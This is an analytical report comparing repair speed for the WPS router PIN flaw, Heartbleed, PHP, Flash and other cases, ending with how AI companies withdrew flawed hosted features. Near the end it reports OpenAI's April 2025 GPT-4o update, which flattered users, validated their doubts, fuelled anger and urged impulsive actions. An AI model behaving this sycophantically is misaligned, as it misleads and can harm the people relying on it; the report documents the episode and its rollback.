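NetRise did not draw a random sample, so its figures don't show that makers fix only one vulnerable router in six. According to Help Net Security's *Many networking devices are still vulnerable to pixie dust attack*, NetRise chose devices that were known to support WPS, had firmware available to analyse, and mattered to the home and small-business market. Half were from TP-Link. Reports also differ on what the number 24 refers to. SecurityWeek's *Decade-Old Pixie Dust Wi-Fi Hack Still Impacts Many Devices* says NetRise analysed 24 models to see whether they were vulnerable, while the passage in Tom's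 Hardware says it found 24 that were. If the second is right, the total leaves out every model that NetRise examined and found safe. The hobbyist's figure of five in eleven has a clear total, but it covers only one person's collection of routers.

The figure of 9.6 years needs care too, because NetRise counted from the disclosure of the flaw and not from the release of each product. The oldest vulnerable firmware it found dates from September 2017, nearly three years after disclosure. On those dates, even a product that had been vulnerable from the start of that period would have waited less than seven years for a patch that came 9.6 years after disclosure. The typical wait was probably much shorter. Vulnerable releases came out 7.7 years after disclosure on average, which suggests a gap of about two years. (This is only a rough guide, since the 7.7 years covers the vulnerable releases as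 a whole and the 9.6 years only the four patched devices.)

This correction does not make the makers look any better. Rather than neglecting old routers for nine years, they released new firmware with a flaw that had been public for years and that, as Tom's Hardware notes, beginners' guides to network security use as an exercise. The study's most damaging finding concerns the 13 supported devices, whose makers were still issuing updates but had left out this fix. Where a maker did patch the flaw, the owner might not have been able to tell, because NetRise found descriptions as vague as "Fixed some security vulnerability".

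NetRise has a commercial interest in these findings, because it advises organisations to analyse the firmware they depend on and sells that kind of service. It also withheld the full list of makers and models, so outsiders cannot check the count, and readers of Tom's Hardware complained that they could not find out whether their routers were on the list. Even the full list might not have told them whether their routers were vulnerable. Heffner told IT Brew that a maker sometimes switches to completely different hardware and firmware under the same model number, so one unit can be vulnerable while another is not.

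## How many routers still had WPS on years later?

A list of vulnerable models doesn't show how many routers with WPS are running in people's homes, so researchers count them by wardriving. They drive around with a laptop and an antenna and record the short announcements that access points broadcast. In March and May 2013, more than a year after disclosure, Sanatinia, Narain and Noubir recorded over 89,000 access points in Boston this way for *Wireless Spreading of WiFi APs Infections using WPS Flaws*. WPS was on in 25,226 of them, or 39% of the roughly 65,000 networks that used WPA or WPA2 encryption.

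### Boston in 2013

The researchers listened on only three radio channels, chosen because many routers use them. They recorded each network's name, location, signal and type of encryption, but none of its traffic. They calculated the share with WPS on among WPA and WPA2 networks because WPS is meant to set up a secure network. Of all the networks they picked up, including open ones and those still using WEP, 28% had WPS on.

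| Neighbourhood | WPA/WPA2 networks | With WPS on | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Allston | 12,157 | 6,149 | 51% |
| South Boston | 11,772 | 5,504 | 47% |
| Back Bay | 22,367 | 7,809 | 35% |
| Fenway | 18,786 | 5,764 | 31% |
| Total | 65,082 | 25,226 | 39% |

The researchers thought that Back Bay's low share might have to do with its higher incomes, but Allston and Fenway both have large student populations and are at opposite ends of the table. The mix of homes and institutions is a more likely explanation because, as Horowitz notes, a typical consumer router supports WPS and a typical business router does not. Fenway is full of colleges, and Back Bay is known for its shops. This still explains only part of the gap. The researchers identified just over 6% of Fenway's access points as institutional, and excluding them all would raise its share only to about a third.

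The paper has some slips. For example, its summary gives 4,901 networks using WEP, but the figures in its table add up to 13,003. The WPS figures do add up.

Sanatinia and colleagues also tested 25 access points from 12 manufacturers and found a lockout on only two. They wrote that the WPS specification did not include a lockout. That was no longer true, because the Wi-Fi Alliance had made one mandatory in January 2012. They did not name the models or give their ages. If most were older units, the result fits the slow progress on Linksys's list but is weaker evidence about routers that were new in 2013.

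### What the Boston figures leave open

The researchers had no count from before disclosure, so the 39% figure doesn't show whether the share had fallen. It could even have risen, because makers were still selling routers with WPS on by default, and some of these must have replaced routers older than WPS.

The last of the four dates for measuring a response is when the feature has gone from most units in use. A share below half also doesn't mean that WPS had reached that point, because many of the access points without it had probably never had it. Dating its disappearance would require knowing how common it was originally.

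A WPS announcement also does not show whether the PIN works or only the button, and it does not always come from a router. In one scan, Horowitz found 127 networks, 92 of which advertised WPS. Five of the 92 were HP printers, which create their own small networks so that phones can print without going through the router. A survey that does not filter out these printers would count each one as another access point with WPS on.

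For both reasons, a count of WPS announcements probably overstates how many networks were open to PIN guessing. The count would also miss any routers that hid WPS but still accepted a PIN, and nobody knows how many there were.

### Romania, Paris and Mexico

The next large count is in *Overview of Romania 802.11 Wireless Security & Statistics* (Leca, 2017). In October and November 2016, Leca covered about 3,000 km in Romania and logged some 100,000 networks with a phone app. WPS was on in 45% of them, with rates of 42% in Bucharest, 51% in other cities and 40% in rural areas.

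Two later counts come from Kaspersky, which sells security software. *How safe is Wi-Fi in Paris?* examined 24,766 public hotspots ahead of the 2024 Olympics and found WPS on 4,864. For *Wardriving assessment across Mexico*, staff drove around stadiums, airports and tourist districts in three host cities ahead of the 2026 World Cup. They found that 45% of access points advertised WPS, ranging from 41% in Monterrey to 47% in Mexico City.

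| Place and time | What the researchers counted | WPS on, share of all networks | WPS on, share of encrypted networks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boston, spring 2013 | All networks in four neighbourhoods | 28% | 39% (WPA/WPA2) |
| Romania, autumn 2016 | All networks, urban and rural | 45% | about 49% (WPA/WPA2) |
| Paris, before the 2024 Olympics | Public hotspots | 20% | no figure |
| Three Mexican cities, before the 2026 World Cup | Networks in busy areas, without car and phone hotspots | 45% | 48% to 54% by city (WPA2/WPA3) |

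The Romanian figure in the last column is an estimate. About 91% of the networks there used WPA or WPA2, and 45% had WPS. If all the networks with WPS also used WPA or WPA2, the share of WPA and WPA2 networks with WPS is 45/91, or 49%. The assumption is reasonable because WPS appears only alongside WPA or WPA2 in the twenty most common configurations that Leca lists.

That column doesn't show that WPS became more common over time, even though the figures outside Paris rise slowly from 39% to about half. No city appears in the table twice, and a public hotspot in a Paris café has little in common with a family's router in Allston. Oughton, Kusuma and colleagues (2021), in *Wi-Fi Wardriving Studies Must Account for Important Statistical Issues*, point out that a survey from the street usually reaches only about the bottom two floors of a building. They also object to researchers generalising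 from a small area without showing that it is representative. In their own data from England, they detected about as many access points per square kilometre in suburbs as in cities, probably because they missed those high above the street.

Repeating a count in the same places can show a trend. Leca compared his encryption figures with a 2012 Romanian survey and found that the share of rural networks that were open had fallen from 22% to 11%. He gives a WPS figure only for 2016, so it doesn't show whether WPS use changed.

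The table shows that WPS was still common in at least some places in the mid-2020s. Few home routers last 14 years, so most of the Mexican access points were probably made well after the disclosure. Makers and internet providers must have kept supplying equipment with WPS on. In those cities at least, much of the market had still not reached the third of the four dates, when new units ship with the feature off or removed.

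But newer equipment is also more likely to have a lockout, so WPS could remain common while the original flaw became rare. Counting the routers that announce WPS doesn't show how many still have the flaw. Kaspersky goes beyond its data when it describes the whole 45% in Mexico as "vulnerable to WPS-based abuse", because its staff only listened for announcements and never tested a PIN. Leca is more careful, acknowledging that makers had patched some versions of WPS. His concern is that most users have no way to prove theirs is safe.

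According to Horowitz, a security company showed in May 2018 that routers from TalkTalk, one of Britain's largest internet providers, still had the original flaw and were open to ordinary PIN guessing.

### What owners knew

A third of people in a pcWRT survey did not know whether WPS was on in their router, and a smaller group wanted to turn it off but did not know how. Craig Hale, who reported the results for TechRadar, adds that 37% of Americans either never updated their router's firmware or did so only once the router stopped working. About 73% had kept the default password for the router's settings.

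PcWRT sells security routers, so it benefits when people worry about the routers they have, and Hale does not report how many people took part. The general picture is still believable. Sanatinia and colleagues cite academic research from 2005 in which more than half of users had left their access point's network name, channel and login at the defaults. Kaspersky observed network names directly in Mexico and found that about 34% were still the ones the maker or provider had set.

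Some of the two-thirds who thought they knew whether WPS was on may have been wrong. Those who had checked had presumably looked at the router's menu, which was inaccurate on some models. Many owners were also afraid to change the settings. Sanatinia and colleagues cite earlier research in which users worried that doing so would break their access point. To disable WPS, these owners would have had to make the kind of change they avoided.

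A default password could also leave a network exposed after its owner turned WPS off. *False Sense of Security on Protected Wi-Fi Networks* (Lim, Abdul Rahman and Sikdar, 2025) examined products from seven router makers in Singapore and found that one maker used the same eight digits for the WPS PIN and the default network password. Anyone who had photographed the router's sticker could still get in with WPS off. Eight-digit passwords are also weak, and the researchers estimate that an attacker could break one within ten minutes.

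### Products that dropped WPS

Some companies left WPS out. Horowitz found that six of the nine mesh systems (sets of linked units that cover a whole house) in a March 2017 PC Magazine round-up did not support it. Google said it omitted WPS from Google Wifi for security reasons, and Eero and Plume gave the same reason. The decision was easier for all three because they were designing new product lines and had no earlier customers who relied on the WPS button.

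At least one router system gained WPS after its release. Ubiquiti's AmpliFi originally had no WPS, which was one reason Horowitz bought two systems for people he knew. A 2017 firmware update added it without any announcement or a way to turn it off. A later update put a switch in the app and turned WPS off by default, but his December scan showed that the network still advertised it.

Phones and computers also moved away from WPS. Horowitz found that Android 7 and 8 supported it but Android 9 did not. Apple's iOS 12 and the version of ChromeOS he tested in February 2019 did not support it, while Windows 10 still prompted people to press the button on the router. Dropping WPS from a phone gives the router's owner one less reason to leave the feature on, but it does not protect the network, because the router still accepts PINs from other devices.

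WPA3, the successor to WPA2, is too rare to have done much to push WPS out, even if the two don't work together. It protected under 6% of the Paris hotspots and only 1.9% of the 1,087 industrial networks that *In Numeris Veritas* (Kampourakis, Smiliotopoulos and colleagues, 2025) identified from a public database. Older devices are part of the reason. As late as August 2026, CableLabs' *Wi-Fi 7 and WPA3 Security Compatibility* (2026) urged manufacturers to support a special compatibility mode because of how these devices behave on networks with the newest security.

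Wi-Fi Easy Connect is the intended replacement for WPS. According to the Wi-Fi software company NetSpot, the owner adds a device by scanning its QR code, using a short-range NFC tag, or downloading the device's details from the cloud. The QR code belongs to the new device, as the PIN does in the safe form of WPS PIN setup, so there is no permanent code on the bottom of the router for a visitor to copy.

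### Routers that the provider controls

Many households use the router their internet provider sends them. In late 2012, Schreuders and Bhat, in *Not All ISPs Equally Secure Home Users*, examined routers that BT, Virgin Media and Sky had recently supplied to British customers. All three had the WPS PIN, a year after disclosure. Together, the companies had about 14 million broadband customers.

The researchers' street survey of 7,847 networks in Leeds did not count WPS, but it shows how long a provider's choice can last. Every network with the default name of BT's earliest Home Hubs still used WEP, while those with the names of newer hubs used WPA2. Among providers, WEP use ranged from 0.4% of Virgin Media's networks to 39% of O2's. Schreuders and Bhat's explanation is that some providers had upgraded their customers' equipment and others had not. That is likelier than a large difference in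 how careful the customers were, since they all lived in the same city.

They recommended that providers track each customer's model and firmware and install updates automatically. Sanatinia and colleagues wanted something similar for all routers, citing Roku's media players, which the company regularly updates over the internet. Owners would then not have had to do anything.

Providers that control their customers' routers don't always turn WPS off, though. TalkTalk supplied its customers' routers, and they were still found vulnerable in 2018. In Mexico, much of the equipment Kaspersky recorded came from a few large providers, and about half of the networks with modern encryption still had WPS on. A provider that ships routers with WPS enabled does so for every home it serves, but if it turns the feature off, it has to pay for the support calls.

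### Should WPS have gone altogether?

Cisco published the most direct call for removing WPS in a blog essay from around 2021. The essay criticizes the industry for neither fixing WPS nor planning its replacement in the fifteen years since the first certified products, which it dates to 2006 (the Wi-Fi Alliance announced them in January 2007). This is a little unfair, because the alliance adopted a lockout rule in 2012, though that rule left the split PIN in place.

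The essay was a response to Miracast, a certification for products that show one device's screen on another, such as a laptop's on a television. Miracast generally requires WPS, and companies were apparently planning to bring Miracast to the 6 GHz band, a newly opened range of frequencies that most of the industry had reserved for modern security, including WPA3. Cisco feared that WPS would spread there "under the cover of Miracast" and reach offices and factories that would never have chosen it. (Those plans also make it doubtful that WPA3 alone would have ended WPS.) Cisco wanted the industry to keep WPS out of 6 GHz, discourage it in the older bands until it could be withdrawn, and speed up work on alternatives.

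The case for keeping WPS is mostly about people who find passwords difficult. Cisco itself describes the argument that WPS avoids unhappy customers and help-desk calls from people who have misconfigured their network. Printers are the obvious example, since the alternative to the button is often to enter a long password on a tiny screen. A household may have to do this several times, since Americans connect an average of five devices to their home Wi-Fi, according to ExpressVPN's *U.S. survey* of 1,000 people. (ExpressVPN sells privacy software, but it has no obvious reason to exaggerate that number.)

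Cisco answers that people who cannot configure Wi-Fi security cannot be expected to understand the risks of WPS either. That is a good argument against leaving the decision to them, but they might not be safer without WPS, because some might go back to a weak password or an open network. Cisco was also slow to warn its customers. Horowitz points out that its instructions for the RV215W, a small office router, still described WPS as secure after an update in November 2018.

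Most of the benefits of WPS come from the button and most of the danger from the router's PIN, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. The button has its own weaknesses. Horowitz describes a neighbour whose device asks to join every half minute for months until someone presses the button, and a bug in six Netgear models let anyone who could press it take over the router. Both attacks require someone to press the button first, whereas PIN guessing requires no action from the owner.

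Security guidelines that the German government issued in November 2018 allowed WPS's push-button method, but permitted the PIN only if it was off by default and the router generated a new one for each device. D-Link's Covr mesh system let owners turn the two methods on and off separately.

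## Is WPS typical of how deployed systems are repaired?

The WPS flaw was repaired at a fairly typical pace for devices that owners have to update themselves. That pace looks slow mainly compared with systems where fewer people have to act, such as web servers run by professionals or software that its maker can switch off remotely. Since the main difference is who controls updates, the comparison starts with devices much like the routers of 2011.

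### Routers and cameras

In *Responsible Disclosure is a Two-Way Street*, Tay, Nath and colleagues (2026) collected 54 published exploits (programs that take advantage of a known flaw) for flaws from 2010 to 2025. They ran every exploit against 3,569 firmware versions from 566 router and camera models, sold under eight brands. Buying the devices would have cost too much, so the researchers ran the firmware in an emulator, software that imitates the hardware. The flaws they describe in detail are unrelated to WPS, so the study is an independent check on whether WPS is typical.

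The researchers counted pairs of one model and one exploit that worked on it, so a router model with five vulnerable firmware versions counted once per exploit. After filtering out crashes with other causes, they had 467 pairs. For 422 of these, they found no public notice that the model had the flaw. In 260 pairs, the exploit worked on the latest firmware, so an owner who had installed every update was still exposed. These 260 pairs involved 181 models. Using ZoomEye, a search engine for internet-connected devices, the researchers found about 1.04 million devices of those models that anyone could reach online.

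Tay and colleagues traced one flaw, published in 2017, through the whole process. A researcher reported it in four Netgear devices. Netgear confirmed the flaw in one, rejected the report for the other three, and identified six more affected devices. The team then got the exploit to work on another five that neither the researcher nor Netgear had mentioned.

| What happened | Devices |
| --- | --- |
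| Netgear confirmed the flaw and patched it | 1 |
| Netgear confirmed the flaw but had ended support | 6 |
| Netgear replied that the device was not vulnerable | 2 |
| Netgear replied that the device did not exist | 1 |
| Nobody had reported the device | 5 |

Netgear therefore patched one of the 15, or one of 12 if it was right about the three it rejected.

Makers usually left a known flaw unpatched because they had stopped supporting the device. Across the study, they had acknowledged 107 pairs and patched 54. Of the other 53, 39 involved devices they no longer supported. Owners may not know that support has ended, because no "giant warning label" flashes up, as Tay says in Arizona State University's *Researchers race against routers and hackers*. Network hardware often stays in service for six, eight or even ten years, according to the same article.

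But makers also neglected products they still supported. Of the 312 models vulnerable to at least one exploit, 139 were still supported when the exploit became public, and the researchers found neither a disclosure nor a patch for 109 of those. Ignoring an old model can also leave a newer one exposed. Asus no longer supported its RT-AC68U router when a flaw in it became public in February 2024, and Tay and colleagues found no patch or notice on the company's website. The RT-AC58U, which received updates until that December, shared much of the same code and had the same flaw.

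The totals are approximate. The researchers rechecked 60 of the 422 undisclosed pairs by hand and confirmed 47, or 78% (they report 81.7%, which doesn't match their own count). At that rate, about 330 of the 422 would be real. They counted the million devices by model and did not test any of them. Some exploits require a login, which the emulator setup supplied automatically, so a stranger could not necessarily break into every device in the count. But the count also leaves out most home devices, which ZoomEye misses because they sit behind another router or a firewall.

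Even allowing generously for these errors, the study suggests that the WPS record is normal. Linksys at least gave owners a list of affected models in February 2012. NetRise found a similar pattern of missing patches for Pixie Dust. Much as Cisco published an incorrect table of WPS switches, D-Link published a notice promising owners of one camera a repaired version that Tay and colleagues could not find. The newest version they could find was still vulnerable.

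Unlike the owners in this study, owners of WPS routers could act on the official warning without waiting for the maker to list their model. The flaw was in a shared specification, so the warning covered nearly every router with WPS.

### Web servers and Heartbleed

On 7 April 2014 the developers of OpenSSL, a free program library that many websites use to encrypt connections, announced a flaw known as Heartbleed. It let a stranger read parts of a server's memory, possibly including passwords and encryption keys. They released a repaired version the same day, so administrators could fix their servers at once. In *The Matter of Heartbleed*, Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues describe scanning the internet repeatedly for the next two months to see how many servers had been fixed.

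| Date in 2014 | Vulnerable share of popular HTTPS sites | Vulnerable share of all public HTTPS servers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 April, disclosure | 24% to 55% (estimate) | no figure |
| 9 April | 11.5% | 6.0% |
| 22 April | no figure | 4.6% |
| 23 April | no figure | 2.6% |
| 4 June | 3.1% | 1.9% |

(HTTPS is the encrypted form of web traffic, and the popular sites are those among the million most visited. The scanner missed up to about a tenth of vulnerable servers, so the measured shares are slightly low.)

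On these figures, administrators had repaired roughly 87% to 94% of the vulnerable popular sites within 58 days. At the same point after the WPS disclosure, Cisco had still not released repaired software for most of its affected business products. At least 44 of the top 100 sites had been vulnerable, but only five still were after 22 hours, and none were after 48.

The fall between 22 and 23 April is the best evidence that control of the update channel matters. Ten networks, nearly all belonging to hosting companies and cloud providers, contained 57% of the vulnerable servers in the first scan. When several of these companies patched their machines, the share of vulnerable servers on the public internet fell by almost half in a day. For a router maker to achieve a similar drop, many thousands of separate owners would have had to act.

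Having an easy way to turn off the flawed feature does not explain why OpenSSL administrators got protection sooner than router owners. Many routers had a menu setting for WPS, but administrators had to rebuild OpenSSL to remove its flawed feature, which was probably more work than installing the repaired version.

Even among professionals, patching nearly stopped after about two weeks. Three weeks after disclosure, the researchers began contacting the operators of servers that were still vulnerable, in two waves, which let them compare operators they had notified with those they had not yet reached. Notification raised patching by 47%, so at least some of the remaining operators were willing to patch once someone told them. It would have been hard to notify the owners of WPS routers in the same way, because a router's broadcasts don't contain its owner's contact details.

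Heartbleed also required operators to replace each vulnerable site's private key and the certificate issued for it, because an attacker might already have copied the key. Only 10% of the popular sites that were vulnerable on 9 April replaced their certificates within a month, and 14% of those kept the old key, which made the replacement useless.

### Flaws that attackers already use

Heartbleed was front-page news, and administrators fix most flaws more slowly. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to exploit, which every organisation should prioritise. According to Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, organisations fully fixed only 26% of them in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. The figures cover more than 13,000 organisations, according to CyberScoop.

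Company equipment that resembles a home router did only a little better. SecurityWeek's *Verizon DBIR Flags Major Patch Delays on VPNs, Edge Appliances* covers an earlier edition of the DBIR, which found that organisations had fully patched barely half of the exploited flaws in devices that connect their networks to the internet.

The security company Qualys supplied some of Verizon's data, and its researcher Abbasi (2026) describes the repair curve in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*. Four weeks after CISA added a flaw to the catalogue, 35% of the affected copies were still unfixed, compared with 27% in 2024. About 9% had no prospect of a fix under current practices. Abbasi blames the volume of work, since the number of copies to fix grew from 69 million to 527 million in four years. He concludes that only automated repair, which Qualys sells, can keep up. Still, the curve has the same shape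 as Heartbleed's, with quick early progress and then a long tail.

He gives a median of nine days from detection to closure, far below Verizon's 43. The most likely explanation is that he counts each copy of a flaw separately, whereas Verizon counts a flaw as fixed only once an organisation has fixed every copy.

### PHP in October 2026

Administrators can also take a service offline while they wait for a repair, as many did in October 2026 because of flaws in PHP, the programming language behind nearly 70% of websites. eSecurity Planet's *PHP Warns of Two Critical Flaws as Emergency Patches Near* (2026) reported that PHP's developers warned of two critical flaws on 20 October and said that fixes were coming. Identifiers for the flaws then leaked, and the developers released the fixes early, on 21 October.

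According to Krebs on Security's *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* (2026), government websites in Europe and elsewhere went offline that day. EconoTimes' *PHP Patches Two Critical Flaws Found Through AI-Assisted Research* (2026) reports that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, shut down supporting services until it could patch safely. The BBC also limited access for a time, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026). A router owner with no WPS switch could similarly take the router offline with Higgins's lamp timer, but the network would still be exposed whenever the household was using it.

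Some sites had protection before their administrators did anything. Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for many websites, told customers that it had added rules at 03:02 UTC to block the attacks. The PHP developers released their fixes at 13:40 UTC, according to a statement by the EU's cybersecurity agency in EconoTimes' *PHP's Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026). No company could have filtered out guesses at a WPS PIN in 2011, because the attacker contacts the home router directly by radio.

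Despite this quick finish, the PHP Foundation, which funds work on the language, acknowledged that one of the flaws had taken months to fix because decisions required consensus and specialists were scarce, according to EconoTimes' *PHP Moves Security Fixes Forward After Vulnerability IDs Leak* (2026). A volunteer, Ondřej Surý, then prepared the packages that let administrators install the repair.

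The fixes covered PHP 8.2 to 8.5, but researchers at the security firm Wiz found that every version from the past decade had at least one of the flaws. Sites on older versions had to upgrade first or rely on someone else to adapt the fix. By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass attacks, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (October 2026). The number of sites that had installed the fix by then is unknown.

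### Adobe Flash and the central off switch

A company that can disable a product for all its users at once may still wait years to do so. Adobe Flash, a browser add-on that played animations, videos and games, was notorious for security flaws. In July 2017 Adobe announced that it would stop updating and distributing Flash at the end of 2020. It ended support on 31 December 2020. On 12 January 2021, almost three and a half years after the announcement, it blocked Flash content from running in its player.

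Adobe gave so much notice because websites, schools and companies would have to replace what they had built with Flash. Google reported in 2017 that the share of desktop Chrome users who visited a page with Flash on a given day had already fallen from 80% to 17% in three years. Even with Adobe's notice, some organisations were not ready. South Africa's tax authority released its own browser in January 2021 so that people could keep using its Flash forms.

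Adobe's control was also incomplete, because it had built the block only into later versions of the player and older copies could still run Flash. Browser makers mostly solved this by removing Flash support through automatic updates, which reached even people who didn't know about Adobe's deadline. WPS had no equivalent, because an update to a phone could not change the router.

Flash is an imperfect comparison with WPS because Adobe was retiring a whole product and kept patching individual flaws until the end. Adobe took three and a half years to withdraw something people depended on, but a patch for a single flaw could arrive much sooner.

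### HAWK, a design that nobody had installed

HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures, which let a recipient check who sent a message. Its designers intended it to withstand future quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. On 28 July 2026 Anthropic published an attack that effectively halved HAWK's key strength (*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, July 2026). One of the company's AI models had found the attack while working with a researcher. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026).

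HAWK and the WPS PIN both had design faults, which no single manufacturer could have fixed by correcting its own code. Unlike the Wi-Fi Alliance, HAWK's designers had no equipment in use to support, so they could withdraw it without breaking anything. One day is therefore about the minimum time for a withdrawal, and it would be unfair to expect a product in millions of homes to be withdrawn as quickly. The comparison does suggest that the best time to look for design faults is before a product ships.

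### Do disclosure and deadlines speed up patches?

Makers seem to release patches sooner once a flaw is public. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) combined records from the CERT Coordination Center and SecurityFocus, a security website. They found that disclosure made a maker that had not yet patched a flaw nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Makers also responded faster to more severe flaws, and more slowly when CERT had not published the flaw. CERT published the WPS flaw and rated it severe, so these findings suggest the makers had strong reasons to patch it quickly.

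Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) reanalysed the team's data, which cover 2001 to 2003. In the raw data, public flaws went unpatched for longer than private ones, perhaps because researchers tended to report the worst flaws privately. After adjusting for severity and other factors, the blog estimated that patches took 35% longer when a flaw stayed private, and a revised model raised this to 63%. Neither estimate deserves much weight, because the models explain little of the variation and the printed results seem to point the other way. A positive coefficient in this kind of model normally means a faster patch.

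A deadline adds pressure before disclosure. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives makers 90 days to release a fix before it publishes the details, with up to 14 more if a fix is nearly ready. Makers had met the deadline for 95.5% of 2,131 flaws by July 2025, according to the team's updated policy page (Google Project Zero, 2019). Before adopting the deadline, its researchers had let makers set the timetable for more than a decade, and many fixes took over six months or never came. The team still applies the 90-day limit. Its *Reporting Transparency* page lists flaws reported to Apple on 30 October 2026 with a deadline of 28 January 2027.

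This is a before-and-after comparison by the team that designed the policy, and other things changed in those years. Schoen (2022), a member of the team, found that the average fix time fell from 67 days for flaws reported in 2019 to 52 days for those reported in 2021. But he warns that makers may treat Project Zero's reports as more urgent than others. Most of the reports went to companies such as Microsoft, Apple and Google, which have large security teams and established ways to deliver updates.

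By that standard, the quickest WPS repairs were late but not extraordinary. Cisco released its fix for the RV110W router 105 days after CERT notified its Linksys division, one day over Project Zero's maximum of 104. Oracle averaged 109 days in Schoen's data, though that average covers only seven flaws. The WPS record is much worse for the many models that had no date for a fix.

Schoen also measured where the time goes in three browser projects whose code is public.

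| Browser project | Days from report to public code fix | Days from code fix to release | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chrome | 5.3 | 24.6 | 29.9 |
| Firefox | 16.6 | 21.1 | 37.8 |
| WebKit (Apple's Safari) | 11.6 | 61.1 | 72.7 |

In all three, writing the fix took less time than getting it into a release. This makes it more plausible that Linksys spent longer on testing and release than on writing the code, as the date in the E4200 file name suggested.

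Publishing an exploit may not add useful pressure to fix a flaw. Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute studied 473 exploited flaws and found that releasing an exploit before a patch gave criminals a head start and did not make companies treat the problem as urgent, according to Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development*. WPS fits this finding, since the early release of PIN-guessing programs did not bring quick repairs.

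All this research measures when makers release patches, only the second of the four dates in a response. Willis (2025), also of Project Zero, points out that a flaw is fixed for users only once they have downloaded and installed the update. Disclosure puts pressure on makers but has little effect on router owners who never hear about it.

### What predicts a long delay

Who controls updates explains more of the difference between these cases than anything else. Hosting companies cut the number of servers vulnerable to Heartbleed within a day, while router owners could wait years for a repair and then fail to install it. Skill also matters, since hosting companies employ specialists. But in Verizon's figures, organisations with technical staff also leave many flaws open when they have to fix each one themselves.

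Delays also grow with the number of parties between whoever writes a repair and whoever needs it. Willis describes an "upstream patch gap", in which a supplier has fixed a component but the companies that build products with it have not yet passed the fix on. Each company has its own testing and release schedule, so the waiting times add up. The WPS lockout also had to pass from the Wi-Fi Alliance to the makers and then to the owners.

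A flaw may never be fixed if the manufacturer stops supporting the product first. This affects cheap, durable hardware most, because a router can keep working for years after its manufacturer stops writing firmware for it. The same problem could arise with AI components that people run on their own machines.

A feature that people depend on takes longer to remove, even when one company controls the whole system. Adobe could block Flash centrally but waited until its users had time to move. HAWK's designers had no users and needed only a day. The WPS PIN falls in between, because households rarely needed it but makers kept it for certification.

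These four factors can't be ranked precisely, because the cases also differ in severity, publicity and age, and no study has measured all four factors together. WPS did badly on all four. A company that can change or withdraw its product centrally avoids much of the trouble with the first three, but it still has to decide how long to keep a flawed feature available for the customers who depend on it.

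## How quickly have AI companies withdrawn flawed features that they host themselves?

In April 2025 OpenAI removed a flawed update to ChatGPT about two days after recognising the problem. Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, kept offering open-ended chat to minors for 13 months after a family sued it over a teenager's death. Both companies host their own services, so control over updates can't explain the difference.

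A company has to notice a flaw, decide to withdraw the feature, and switch it off. Hosting the feature helps mainly with the last step. Six cases from 2024 to 2026 have enough published dates to show which steps took the longest. For each case, the table lists the earliest warning on public record, though the company may have had earlier ones.

| Case | First known warning | Public disclosure | First restriction | Full withdrawal |
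| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft's Recall | Between 20 May and 7 June 2024 | Between 20 May and 7 June 2024 | 7 June 2024 | 13 June 2024, before general release; released in 2025 |
| Character.AI's open-ended chat for minors | By October 2024 | October 2024 | October 2024 | 25 November 2025 |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o update | Before 24 April 2025 | Week of 28 April 2025 | 27 April 2025 | About 29 April 2025 |
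| OpenAI's searchable ChatGPT conversations | By 31 July 2025 | By 31 July 2025 | 31 July 2025 | In stages from 31 July 2025 |
| xAI's editing of photos of real people | By early January 2026 | Early January 2026 | 9 January 2026 | Incomplete on 28 January 2026 |
| Anthropic's tests on live websites | 28 September 2026 | 9 October 2026 | By 9 October 2026 | Suspended by 9 October 2026 |

Two of the six are not hosted features in the ordinary sense. Recall runs on the customer's own PC, but Microsoft chooses its default setting. The other is a testing practice that Anthropic suspended, which no customer used.

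### Two days at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one withdrawal day by day. The company began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished on Friday. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. Staff monitored the reaction over the weekend and knew by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the worst effects. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable.

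Linksys had also repaired its E1200 router in two stages, but ChatGPT's users didn't have to install anything or even know about the problem. For ChatGPT, the last three of the four dates used to measure a response (a working repair, new units without the flaw, and the flaw's disappearance from most systems in use) fell within a day or two of each other.

OpenAI also had an earlier version to go back to, one that people had already used. The makers of WPS routers had no older, safer PIN to restore. (OpenAI withdrew only this update, and retired GPT-4o itself later.)

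The same control had let OpenAI spread the flaw just as quickly. OpenAI released the update in about a day on a service that, according to its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used each week. A router maker would need years of sales to reach that many people. The rollback could not help anyone who had already acted on bad advice.

### Copies in the search engines

A hosted feature can leave copies of users' data on computers the company doesn't control. ChatGPT users could share a conversation through a link, and a checkbox let search engines list it. Fast Company found nearly 4,500 of these conversations in Google's results, according to The Washington Times (2025). Some were extremely private, and many people had published theirs by accident, as the software developer Willison (2025) noted.

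Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI at first defended the checkbox's label as "sufficiently clear". On 31 July 2025 its security chief, Dane Stuckey, announced that the company was removing the option because it gave people too many chances to share things they hadn't meant to. He called the option a short-lived experiment, which would mean the company didn't defend it for long.

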